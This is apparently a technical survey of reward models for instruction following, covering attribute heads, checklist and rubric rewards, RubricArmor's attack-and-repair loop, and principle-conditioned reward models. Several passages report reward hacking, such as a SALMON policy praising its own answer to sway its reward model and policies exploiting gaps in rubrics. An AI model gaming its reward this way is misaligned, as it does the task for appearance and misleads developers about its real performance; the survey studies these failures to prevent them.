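| Feature of the text | Attribute as perceived | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Factual and informative | 0.09 |
| Length | Covers several viewpoints | 0.09 |
| Lists and headings | Helpful and relevant | 0.07 |
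| Lists and headings | Creative | 0.06 |
| Refusal language | Helpful and relevant | −0.05 |
| Numbers and capitalized words | Factual and informative | 0.01 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpful and relevant | 0.01 |

Length and lists predicted perceived factuality and helpfulness better than the two measures the researchers designed for those attributes. However, all the coefficients are small and show only association. Longer answers may contain more facts, and similarity to the prompt is a crude measure of relevance. When the researchers used the chosen answer's own features instead of its lead over the alternatives, the coefficient for similarity to the prompt rose to 0.07 and the one for length and factuality rose to 0.16. Participants also rated only the answer they had liked best, so a good overall impression may have raised all seven ratings.

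The same study contains evidence that people do tell attributes apart. Before the conversations, participants stated how important each attribute was to them. Those who cared more about an attribute gave higher ratings to language models that other participants had perceived as strong on it. On average, a one-standard-deviation increase in stated importance raised the weight on the attribute by 0.93 rating points. When Chen and colleagues deliberately matched each importance rating with the wrong attribute, the effect disappeared (−0.06).

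Models that seemed strong on one of the seven perceived attributes still usually seemed strong on the others. After the researchers removed this shared impression of quality, the effect fell to 0.29 but remained clearly above zero. Attribute ratings therefore contain distinct information, at least when averaged over many people and answers. A reward model needs that information for each response, where a general impression and noise in the rater's judgment may obscure it.

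### Can the trained heads tell them apart?

HelpSteer2 argues that a verbosity head helps a reward model keep length separate from quality. The paper's largest model trained on the HelpSteer2 dataset, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, had the best overall score on RewardBench in June 2024, 92.0%.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) checked the separation directly in *RM-Bench*. Their benchmark contains correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt, each in a concise and a detailed version. With perfect heads, the correctness score would depend only on whether the response is correct, and the verbosity score only on whether it is concise or detailed. A plot of one score against the other would then show four separate groups.

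In the plots, correctness scores clearly separated the two responses only for safety prompts, where one response refuses and the other complies. In mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong responses overlapped heavily. The model's overall accuracy was also higher on safety (87.5%) than in the other two domains (about 60%).

This is a serious failure for a model whose main selling point is a separate score for correctness. But overlapping scores don't prove that length influenced the correctness score, since the model may have failed to detect the errors. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong solutions, so they look alike, and finding a mistake can require working through the whole problem. Training on HelpSteer2 probably did little to prepare the model for this, because the researchers filtered out prompts that contained code, as the annotators had no expertise in programming.

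*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) reports a better result with heads for accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity. A language model wrote five versions of each of 200 good responses, damaging a different quality in each version, and human reviewers corrected the edits. The heads' scores reflected the intended damage, both on average and across individual responses. A compliance score that drops when only compliance gets worse is close to what a developer wants from an adherence score. The score would also have to stay low when a disobedient response becomes more polished, but the test didn't cover this because it only made good responses worse.

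### Training one score and several attributes together

Attribute ratings are expensive, so attribute models usually learn from far less human data than single-score models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, propose training both kinds of output on one network. Their method, SMORM, adds the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat a_k-a_k)^2 .$$

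The comparisons and the ratings can come from different prompts and responses. After training, a developer can use the single score, the average of the attribute scores, or both. ODIN, by contrast, trains both of its heads on comparisons.

The paper's first theorem says that a high single score puts a floor under the average attribute score. If $r_s$ is the single score and $r_m$ the average over the attribute heads, then

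$$r_m(x,y)\ \ge\ c\,r_s(x,y)-\varepsilon .$$

The constant $c$ is the average lead of winners over losers in the attribute average $r_m$, divided by their average lead in the single score $r_s$, both measured on the preference data. If winners lead by 0.5 on the attribute average and by 2 on the single score, $c$ is 0.25. A response with a single score of 4 then has an attribute average of at least $1-\varepsilon$. The theorem assumes that winners don't trail losers on the attributes overall, which is reasonable for ordinary preference data.

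The floor is weakest where the attributes measure something new, because $\varepsilon$ grows with the part of the attribute heads that the single score doesn't reflect. It also applies only to the average across attributes, so a response could meet it with high coherence and low adherence.

According to a second theorem, joint training reduces the expected error of both kinds of output. Both sets of labels provide information about the shared network, so the estimate of its parameters becomes less noisy. This holds for large samples and again requires the attributes to be positively related to overall preference. The theorem assumes that the labels are right apart from random noise, so it can't show that joint training corrects a bias shared by all the raters.

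Zhang and colleagues tested the method with two language models, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. They combined either 400,000 comparisons with the UltraFeedback ratings or 40,000 comparisons with HelpSteer2. Average accuracy on RewardBench improved in every setting, by 3.5 to 9.3 points for the single score and by 4.4 to 13.9 points for the attribute average. The results for the Chat Hard subset look different from these averages.

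| Model and number of comparisons | Single score: alone | Single score: joint | Attribute average: alone | Attribute average: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 38.0% | 45.5% | 50.0% | 48.3% |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.0% | 39.3% |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 52.4% | 55.3% | 65.1% | 61.0% |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 51.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% | 61.8% |

The single score improved in all four settings, while the attribute average barely improved in two and got worse in the other two. So when the better-looking response was not the correct one, learning to predict ratings helped the single score, but learning from comparisons did little for the attribute scores. In the settings with HelpSteer2, this may be partly because the unweighted average rewards verbosity and complexity as much as correctness.

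The joint models also saw more labels than the models trained alone. A smaller experiment was closer to a fair test because its comparisons and ratings both came from UltraFeedback. In it, joint training raised the single score's accuracy on Chat Hard from 40.7% to 43.4%. This gain supports attribute training, but the model was still wrong more often than right.

Joint training also helped when the reward model was used to train a policy. GPT-4o preferred responses from a policy trained with the joint model's single score over those from a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, by 76% to 24%. GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail, among other things, so this comparison measures overall preference more than adherence.

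### What the labels have to separate

Separate heads can distinguish adherence from polish only if their labels do. Raters have to judge adherence without giving credit for polish, and the data has to include enough responses that have one without the other. If every response that follows instructions is also polished, a head trained on even flawless adherence ratings can learn to predict them from polish, because polish predicts the ratings as well as adherence does.

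Better data can greatly improve a reward model without any change to the rating scales. In the HelpSteer2 paper, Llama 3 70B reached 66.1% accuracy on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer and 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2. On Chat Hard, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 80.3%. The newer dataset had more annotators per response, but also different prompts and better responses, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered most.

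The natural next step is to rate adherence on its own scale, including both polished responses that ignore the instruction and plain ones that follow it. The single-flaw edits in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* suggest a way to produce such responses cheaply. Raters would also need clear criteria, since even trained annotators agreed only moderately on coherence. Such criteria are hard to write for a general adherence scale, because what counts as following the instruction changes with every prompt, and a prompt with five conditions still gets only one rating.

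## The case for scoring against a checklist drawn from the request

A checklist avoids fitting one adherence scale to every prompt. A person or a language model breaks the prompt into separate requirements, a judge or a program checks each one, and a formula combines the results. For the two-sentence explanation of inflation, the checklist could have two items: whether the response explains inflation, and whether it has exactly two sentences.

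Scoring against a checklist could separate adherence from generic quality because each question is narrow and comes from the prompt. A judge asked which response is better may reasonably give credit for a pleasant tone, but tone doesn't affect whether a response has the two sentences the user requested. If the user had asked for ten sentences, the checklist would change, and so would the score of the same response. An ordinary reward model has to learn from data how the score should depend on the request.

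*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a sentence with the word "dense", and two responses each use the word in a grammatical sentence about a forest. A reward model from the Skywork family scored them 33.1 and 8.0. A judge with a checklist (does the text contain the word, and is it a coherent sentence?) gave them 97.3 and 96.6 out of 100. Both responses did what the user asked, so the large gap between the reward model's scores must reflect something other than instruction adherence.

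### Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback

The method in that paper is called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). It starts with 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

The simplest way to get a checklist is to ask a language model to extract one from the instruction, but the result may just restate the instruction. In another method, four smaller models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, first answer each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then uses these answers to list the ways a response could fail, as yes-or-no questions, and gives each question a weight from 0 to 100. In a manual check of 50 instructions, these checklists scored 90% for testing one thing per item, compared with 68% for directly extracted ones.

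The same large model then acts as the judge, using the instruction, a response and one checklist item to give a score from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the program averages the scores. The judge is instructed to ignore qualities that the item doesn't mention. In the main example, a user wants a factual and funny explanation of a vegan meat substitute. An answer that is rich in facts but not funny still gets 100 on the item about factual detail.

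Some items, such as the presence of a keyword, can be checked exactly by a short program. A language model writes one only when it is confident that the program will need no approximation. The program scores the item 0 or 100, and RLCF averages that with the judge's score. If the judge gave a five-paragraph explanation of inflation 40 points for the two-sentence limit because it was polished, the program's 0 would lower the item's score to 20. Using the program alone would correct the score to 0, but programs can also be wrong. When a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, the program passed a garbled mixture of languages that the judge scored 0.

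With $s_k$ for the score on item $k$ and $w_k$ for its weight, the overall score is the weighted average

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The policy writes two responses to each prompt. RLCF keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one checklist item, labels the response with the higher overall score as preferred, and trains the policy on these pairs with DPO. Selecting pairs by the difference in overall score worked about equally well, so the choice of pairs probably doesn't explain the method's results.

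### What RLCF changed

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared RLCF with four other ways of labeling the pairs. The table shows three of them: the Skywork reward model, ArmoRM, and the same 72-billion-parameter judge giving an overall score without a checklist. The fourth, which had the judge rate four fixed qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, lowered both IFEval scores. The strict score checks the response as written, and the loose score allows for minor clean-up first. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test detailed constraints, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare responses to more general requests.

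| Benchmark | Before | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge, no checklist | RLCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| IFEval, loose | 75.0 | 75.8 | 73.8 | 73.0 | 77.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

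The most informative comparison is with the judge that had no checklist, because it used the same model, nearly the same instructions and the same number of scores, 25. RLCF did better on every row. RLCF also used programs, but it still reached 73.8 on FollowBench without them, so the checklist accounts for most of the difference there.

The Skywork reward model produced the best policy on both general benchmarks, but that policy lost 4.5 points on strict IFEval. One would expect this from a score that merges adherence with generic quality. But the pattern isn't entirely consistent, since both reward models raised InFoBench nearly as much as RLCF did.

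RLCF was the only method that improved scores on all five benchmarks, but it gained only 0.1 points on strict IFEval. Its advantage also depended on the starting model. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction tuning, RLCF raised the FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat raised it to 55.8.

FollowBench also reports results by type of constraint. RLCF's largest gain was on content constraints, such as a request to consider inflation rates when answering a question about interest rates. It raised this score from 60.0 to 66.4, while both reward models lowered it. Removing the programs from RLCF lowered the content score to 55.2 but raised the format score from 64.0 to 68.7. One would expect programs to matter most for format, so these breakdowns are probably noisy.

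Checklist quality mattered. With directly extracted checklists, the policy's strict IFEval score fell to 69.5 and its FollowBench score rose only to 72.8, though its InFoBench score improved just as much.

The researchers also used checklist scores to choose between responses in RewardBench. The scores were right on 80.7% of Chat Hard pairs, compared with 76.8% for ArmoRM, but on only 71.4% of safety pairs, compared with ArmoRM's 90.5%. As with other measures of adherence, correct refusals need separate handling.

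### VerIF: code for hard constraints, a reasoning model for soft ones

RLCF averages the scores from a judge and a program on the same item. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one or the other, depending on the type of constraint. It uses code to check hard constraints, which concern length, format or keywords. For soft constraints, such as style and content, it uses QwQ-32B, a language model trained to reason at length before answering.

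To build the training set, Peng and colleagues took existing instructions with good responses and had a language model describe constraints that each response already satisfied. They then added these constraints to the instruction. Drawing them from an existing response avoids most unrealistic combinations. Scripts added length limits based on the response's actual length. The training set has about 22,000 instructions, with an average of 6.2 constraints each. About 78% of the constraints are soft. A language model also wrote the checking code, and the researchers found almost no errors when they inspected it.

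During reinforcement learning, the reward is

$$R(x,y)=\tfrac12\big(\text{Code}(y,C_h)+\text{LLM}(y,C_s)\big),$$

where $C_h$ and $C_s$ are the hard and soft constraints. Each term is 1 if the response meets all the constraints of that type and 0 otherwise. A response that breaks one of four hard constraints therefore gets the same reward as one that breaks all four. RLCF would give partial credit.

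Peng and colleagues trained Tülu 3 SFT, a model fine-tuned on example responses but not yet trained with rewards. They repeated the training with parts of the verifier removed. The scores are percentages on three tests of constraint following. Multi-IF is measured on the third turn of a conversation.

| Verifier | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
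| Code for hard, model for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Model for both | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Model for soft, hard unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard, soft unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

Removing the code that checks hard constraints lowered the IFEval score by 8.3 points, but nothing else checked them in that run. When the reasoning model checked them instead, the score fell by only 2.8 points. So most of the benefit comes from checking these constraints at all, and a smaller part from checking them with code.

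Removing the reasoning model lowered the IFEval score by 9.8 points, even though code can check all of IFEval's constraints. Training with code alone made the policy worse on CFBench than it was before training. Rewarding only what a program can verify therefore neglected the rest of the prompt, and it also seems to have taught the verifiable part poorly.

The choice of judge also mattered. IFEval fell from 84.5 to 76.9 when the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length. The judge has to assess all the soft constraints in one pass, which may be too hard without step-by-step reasoning.

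VerIF's reward has no term for generic quality, so fluent writing doesn't raise the reward unless it influences the judge. The reward also has no separate term for the request, so the policy can raise its score without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking.

### Writing rubrics automatically

Experts can write good rubrics, but not for every prompt in a training set, so developers mostly have language models write them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) starts from a reference answer to a medical or scientific question and derives 7 to 20 items, each labeled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The generator in *QUBRIC* (2026) compares a stronger response with a weaker one. It turns every explicit constraint in the prompt into a critical item, then adds items for whatever the stronger response did better.

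These comparisons can reveal requirements the user left unstated, but they can also introduce generic quality into the checklist. If the stronger response is also longer and better organized, the generator may list those features as requirements.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how far generated rubrics fall short of human ones. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses, favoring cases where the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long, was better formatted or sounded more confident. Experts wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no items for each prompt without seeing the responses. Judges then chose the better response with no rubric, with a rubric they had generated, or with the experts' rubric.

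| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The judges scored low without a rubric partly because the pairs were chosen to be misleading. Still, the same judges did far better with human rubrics, so they could apply good criteria but often failed to write them. Between 54% and 76% of generated items, depending on the method, matched nothing in the human rubric.

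The gap between generated and human rubrics was smaller on the roughly 100 pairs about instruction following. Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.2% on those pairs with generated rubrics and 85.5% with human ones, compared with 58.1% and 85.3% across the whole benchmark. Explicit constraints are relatively easy to copy from a prompt, but unstated requirements are harder to identify. When one user asked for code to convert "all" SQL queries to another database language, the human rubric required the response to admit that this was unrealistic, while the generated rubric required specific libraries that the user had never mentioned.

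Such invented requirements can make a rubric reject almost every correct response. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a judge passed 95.8% of correct reports when it used six handwritten checks, but only 4.2% when it used twelve generated ones. It rejected every flawed report with either list. Nearly all the generated checks that correct reports failed demanded content outside the specified output. Using such checks as a reward would train a policy to add material nobody requested.

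### RubricArmor: attack the rubric, then repair it

A generated rubric can also omit something important, and reinforcement learning will tend to find the omission. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such gaps before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, uses several language-model agents in a loop:

1. An initial agent writes a rubric from the prompt.
2. An attacker writes a response that should pass every item but fail the task, and describes the flaw.
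3. A verifier checks the response against the rubric. The attack proceeds only if every item passes.
4. A separate judge, who sees neither the rubric nor the scores, decides whether the flaw is real and does substantial harm.
5. If so, a repair agent revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the flawed response now fails at least one item and a reviewer confirms that the other valid items are intact.

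The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. In one example, the initial rubric checked only whether a response named Paris as the capital of France. A response that did so but placed Paris in Asia got full marks, and the repaired rubric added the missing factual check.

The same process could catch a polished response that ignores a constraint. If the rubric for the inflation prompt omitted the two-sentence limit, an attacker could submit an excellent five-paragraph explanation. The rubric would be repaired only if the quality judge treated the extra length as a substantial failure, which it might not do when the explanation is otherwise strong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this judge's errors can carry over into the rubric.

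Across nine sets of response pairs, scoring with repaired rubrics identified the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the initial rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. On Chat Hard, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 78.7%. The average rubric on one benchmark grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 items, so the gain came from better items.

Having the attacker write an actual flawed response was important. When it only described possible flaws, average accuracy was 71.7%, and Chat Hard accuracy fell below that of the initial rubrics. When it wrote responses without trying to exploit the rubric, average accuracy was 72.8%.

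The researchers also trained three policies with the rubrics as rewards. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate rose from 28.9% to 33.6% with repaired rubrics and to 30.2% with unrepaired ones. The instruction-following score on HealthBench-Hard, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, measures adherence more directly. It rose from 41.6 to 44.4 with repaired rubrics and barely changed with unrepaired ones, ending at 41.4. For the other two policies, the best competing method matched repaired rubrics on this score.

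Repairing a rubric doesn't guarantee that it is sound. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests generated rubrics on tasks that can't be completed, where an honest response has to admit this. On 45 difficult cases, the lowest rate of rewarding exploitative answers was 36%.

### Items that fit any prompt

A rubric can contain items that have little to do with the request. A prompt-specific item, such as "has exactly two sentences", states something the prompt requires and most other prompts don't. A generic item, such as "is clear and comprehensive", could go into any rubric unchanged.

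Generic items can outweigh a broken constraint. Suppose a rubric has $n$ prompt-specific items and $m$ generic ones, all with equal weight. A plain response that follows every instruction but meets none of the generic items scores $n$. A polished response that meets every generic item but breaks one constraint scores $n-1+m$. The two tie when $m=1$, and the polished response wins when $m$ is 2 or more, so the ranking can be wrong even if the judge scores every item correctly.

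Developers disagree about whether checklist items should be general or specific to the request. The instructions for the rubric generator in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) require every item to be a universal principle and reject any that mention the topic, though they do separate "hard rules", taken from the user's explicit requirements, from "principles" such as clarity and sound reasoning. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) instead requires each item to be tied to what the user asked and rules out generic writing advice.

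RLCF's checklists mix items specific to the request with items about generic quality. One prompt is a question about how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service. Two of the five items on its checklist concern that question. The other three, which together carry 57% of the weight, require a logical flow, no irrelevant information and concision.

RLCF also adds the same item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It requires the response to address the request directly, without excess material, and to match the context in tone. The researchers added it because early policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. This item measures adherence despite its generic wording, because a judge needs the prompt to decide whether a response addresses the request. Items that a judge can assess without the prompt,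 such as logical flow, reward generic quality.

A developer who wants a measure of adherence can at least see these items and delete them.

### Narrow questions, swayed answers

Even with a prompt-specific rubric, a good overall impression may affect the judge's answer to a narrow question. Psychologists have documented this halo effect in human ratings since 1920. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore has its judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs. RLCF does the same, whereas VerIF's judge assesses all the soft constraints together.

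The risk is greater when the judge also makes the final choice. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, the rubric required complete, ready-to-use replacement code. The judge noted that one response lacked it, then chose that response anyway for its better explanation. Having a program add up the item scores would prevent this error, but it wouldn't help if the judge had wrongly marked the item as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found judges making this kind of mistake, giving credit for content that was merely on the right topic.

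One approach is to tell the judge what to disregard. The judge's instructions in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) forbid adding unstated criteria or penalizing brevity. Under these instructions, a response with a seriously wrong central claim should normally score below 40 on correctness, however long, confident or well presented it is.

There is some evidence that rubrics limit the influence of length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), all six judges gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, probably because the longer answers usually covered more of the question's criteria. But two groups of answers that differed in average length by a factor of 2.3 had almost identical average scores, 0.875 and 0.868. These answers averaged only about 230 and 520 characters, so the result may not hold when a five-paragraph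 essay is compared with a two-sentence answer.

Judges may also favor the style of their own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points on HealthBench. The bias was comparatively low on items about instruction following, which are easier to verify. This supports the idea that a judge's overall impression affects the score less when the questions are narrow and concrete.

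*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested checklists with eight judges. Six of the judges did worst without a checklist on the test set by Zeng and colleagues, which includes polished answers to the wrong instruction. But when the judges rated single responses from 1 to 5, using checklists only where their ratings were inconsistent did not significantly improve the results. The judges gave the overall rating themselves after answering the checklist items, so a good impression of the response could still affect the rating.

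## The case for telling the reward model what to judge

Developers expect a policy to follow instructions but usually give its reward model no instructions beyond the user's prompt. The reward model has to learn from past comparisons how much to penalize a clear explanation that breaks a two-sentence limit. If reward models could follow instructions too, a developer could state this directly instead.

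Researchers have built instruction-conditioned reward models in two ways. Some models take a judging principle as an extra input, for example "prefer the response that does exactly what the user asked, even if it is plainer". Others take only the prompt and response but train on contrasting prompts, so that they learn how a response's score should change when the user's request changes.

### SALMON: a principle as part of the input

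Giving a reward model its principles at scoring time goes back to *SALMON*, in which Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a chatbot with very little human labeling. Their language model wrote two responses to each prompt and judged them under one written principle at a time. They measured its preference as the difference between the log probabilities it gave to the answers "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of the two responses.

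Each training example for the reward model combined a prompt, its responses and a random selection of principles, some of them negated. The label came from the principle with the largest difference in preference. Suppose the judge favors response A by 0.5 for concision and response B by 2 for honesty. The difference for honesty is larger, so B wins. Negating the honesty principle makes A win instead, although the prompt and both responses are the same. A reward model can't fit such reversals if it ignores the principles.

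Some of the negations were not exact opposites of their principles. The "concise" principle calls for a response that addresses the task efficiently, and its negation calls for one that avoids addressing the task. This contrast probably teaches the model more about doing the task than about length.

During reinforcement learning, the reward model received three randomly chosen principles for each prompt. In early runs, the policy found three ways to raise its score:

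- It gave general advice where the user needed a concrete solution.
- It praised its own answer, which disrupted the reward model's evaluation.
- It taught more than the user wanted, for example by adding a similar problem after solving a math problem.

The usual remedy is to collect new human preferences on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. Sun and colleagues instead wrote an additional principle against each habit and gave these principles to the same reward model during training. They describe the principles as markedly effective. But they found the habits by inspecting responses, so their method only covers exploits that somebody notices.

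Reinforcement learning raised the chatbot's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by GPT-4, from 6.91 to 7.37. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with over a million human preferences, scored 6.88. The principles may not account for the whole gain, because the researchers also added a bonus for length to the reward. They also acknowledge that the best principle depends on the prompt, which random selection mostly doesn't take into account.

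### RewardAnything: ranking responses under any principle

SALMON showed that a reward model could use principles in training a chatbot, but it didn't systematically test whether the model could follow new ones. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, built a model and a benchmark to test this. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and kept 50 for the benchmark.

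RewardAnything receives a principle, a prompt and several responses. It writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the responses. To create the training labels, four large language models scored and ranked responses under each principle, and an algorithm kept the orderings on which enough of them agreed. The training set had about 4,000 examples, each containing a list of responses, which made it equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

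Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. For each evaluation the model wrote, the training reward was

$$0.15\,r_f+0.85\,r_a,$$

where $r_f$ covers format, including whether the scores and the ranking agree, and $r_a$ measures how closely they match the labels. Getting a pair in the wrong order costs more when the labeled scores are far apart. If three responses should score 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two is a worse error than swapping the last two.

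The benchmark, RABench, uses prompts from RewardBench. Ten language models tried to answer each prompt in line with a principle, and the four judges ranked the results. Two people then checked each ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept the 1,002 that both considered valid. RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B before training. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%, but it was also one of the judges that produced the rankings.

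This is a large improvement, though RABench doesn't fully separate following a principle from writing well. All ten models were meant to follow the principle, and the stronger ones probably both followed it better and wrote better. FsfairX, an ordinary single-score reward model, got 71.4% without being trained to use principles. A stricter test would keep the same responses and reverse the principle.

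On RM-Bench, Yu and colleagues gave the model a principle that put factual accuracy above style and length. It scored 86.4% overall and 84.4% on the hard part, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% on the hard part with the same principle, so training accounts for the ten-point difference. But a model can score this high without a principle, as the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model did when it reached 86.5% on the hard part.

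The way the model learned to use principles also affected its accuracy. When Yu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, accuracy on RABench fell to 62.3%, below that of the untrained model. Accuracy was 73.9% without written reasoning at scoring time.

A principle can also deal with refusals, which pure measures of adherence get wrong. In a case study, Yu and colleagues wrote a single principle that favored refusing harmful requests gently, offering alternatives, and answering safe requests. They used RewardAnything with this principle to train a policy on 2,000 prompts. After training, the policy still refused most unsafe requests and wrongly refused slightly fewer safe ones, and more of its refusals were constructive. An ordinary reward model would have needed new preference data to reward this combination of behaviors.

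None of this guarantees that the reward model will measure adherence. Several of the 200 principles describe generic quality, such as a clear and well-organized flow of information, and a model that follows them will reward generic quality. To measure adherence, the developer has to choose a principle about the user's request, and the reward model still has to determine what that request requires.

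### Principles the model writes for itself

If the right principle depends on the prompt, the reward model could write the principle itself. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model that writes principles for each prompt and set of responses, discusses the responses in light of them, and gives each response a score from 1 to 10. This resembles writing a rubric for each prompt, except that one model writes the principles and applies them in a single pass. The system can repeat the process several times and add up the scores, so that different sets of principles contribute to the result.

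Before building their reward model, the DeepSeek researchers tested whether principles help. They compared judging without principles, with principles the judge had written, and with only those GPT-4o principles that had led to scores matching the correct answer. The table's last column covers response pairs based on IFEval's checkable constraints.

| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval pairs |
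|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0% | 57.3% |

GPT-4o's own principles didn't help it, and filtering them required knowing the right answer. The weaker judge gained much more on Chat Hard, but on constraints even filtered principles added less than two points for either judge. Knowing what to look for evidently doesn't help much if the judge can't reliably count words or check a format.

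DeepSeek-GRM therefore learns to write better principles through reinforcement learning. When it compares several responses, it receives a reward of 1 if the best one gets the highest score, and −1 otherwise. The reward depends only on the scores, not on the quality of the principles or the discussion, so a model could write an irrelevant principle, pick the winner by its polish, and still receive full reward. Yu and colleagues raise a different objection, that one pair of responses can deserve opposite rankings under different principles. If the model chooses its own principle, then the model, rather than the developer, decides which ranking applies.

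### Comparing two prompts for the same response

Training on contrasting prompts doesn't require anyone to write a principle. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, reverse the usual comparison. Instead of asking which of two responses better fits a prompt, they ask which of two prompts better fits a response. Their response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model, presented at the conference ICLR in 2026, is

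$$P(x_1\succ x_2\mid y)=\frac{e^{r(x_1,y)}}{e^{r(x_1,y)}+e^{r(x_2,y)}}=\sigma\big(r(x_1,y)-r(x_2,y)\big).$$

The response $y$ stays the same, and the two prompts differ only in a length constraint. A program can build the training examples from ordinary preference pairs, because it only has to count words. Suppose the prompt is "Explain inflation", the preferred response has 180 words and the rejected one has 60. The program could add these two comparisons:

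- The 180-word response should score higher under "Explain inflation" than under "Explain inflation in 100 words or less", since it breaks the limit.
- The 60-word response should score higher under "Explain inflation in 100 words or less" than under "Explain inflation", since it meets the limit.

Let $x^1$ be the original prompt $x$ with a limit that the preferred response $y_c$ breaks, and $x^2$ the prompt with a limit that the rejected response $y_r$ meets. The additional loss is

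$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x^1,y_c)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(x^2,y_r)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The reward model trains on these comparisons together with the ordinary ones, which still teach it which response people prefer.

Adding length limits to ordinary preference pairs works less well. Cai and colleagues found that models trained this way quickly learn the limits but overfit to length and become worse at judging content. Mao and colleagues had a similar problem with their reversed length requests, where length alone decided the label. When two prompts are compared on the same response, the response's length can't explain why one prompt should win.

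### Why generic quality cancels

Consider a score that is the sum of a prompt-related part $r_1(x,y)$ and a prompt-free part $r_2(y)$, as in the information-theoretic split. The difference between the response's scores under the two prompts is

$$\big[r_1(x_1,y)+r_2(y)\big]-\big[r_1(x_2,y)+r_2(y)\big]=r_1(x_1,y)-r_1(x_2,y).$$

When a pair contains the same response under two different prompts, the part of the reward that doesn't depend on the prompt cancels out, including any generic quality that nobody measured. A reward model that ignores the prompt gives both the same score, so its loss is 0.69, the same as guessing. It can't lower this loss by learning to prefer fluent or well-formatted text.

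In the four-response example from the first section, the polished response scores 2.2 under an instruction it obeys and 1.6 under one it disobeys. The plain response scores 1.0 and 0.4. The difference is 0.6 for both, so the 1.2 points for polish don't affect the comparison.

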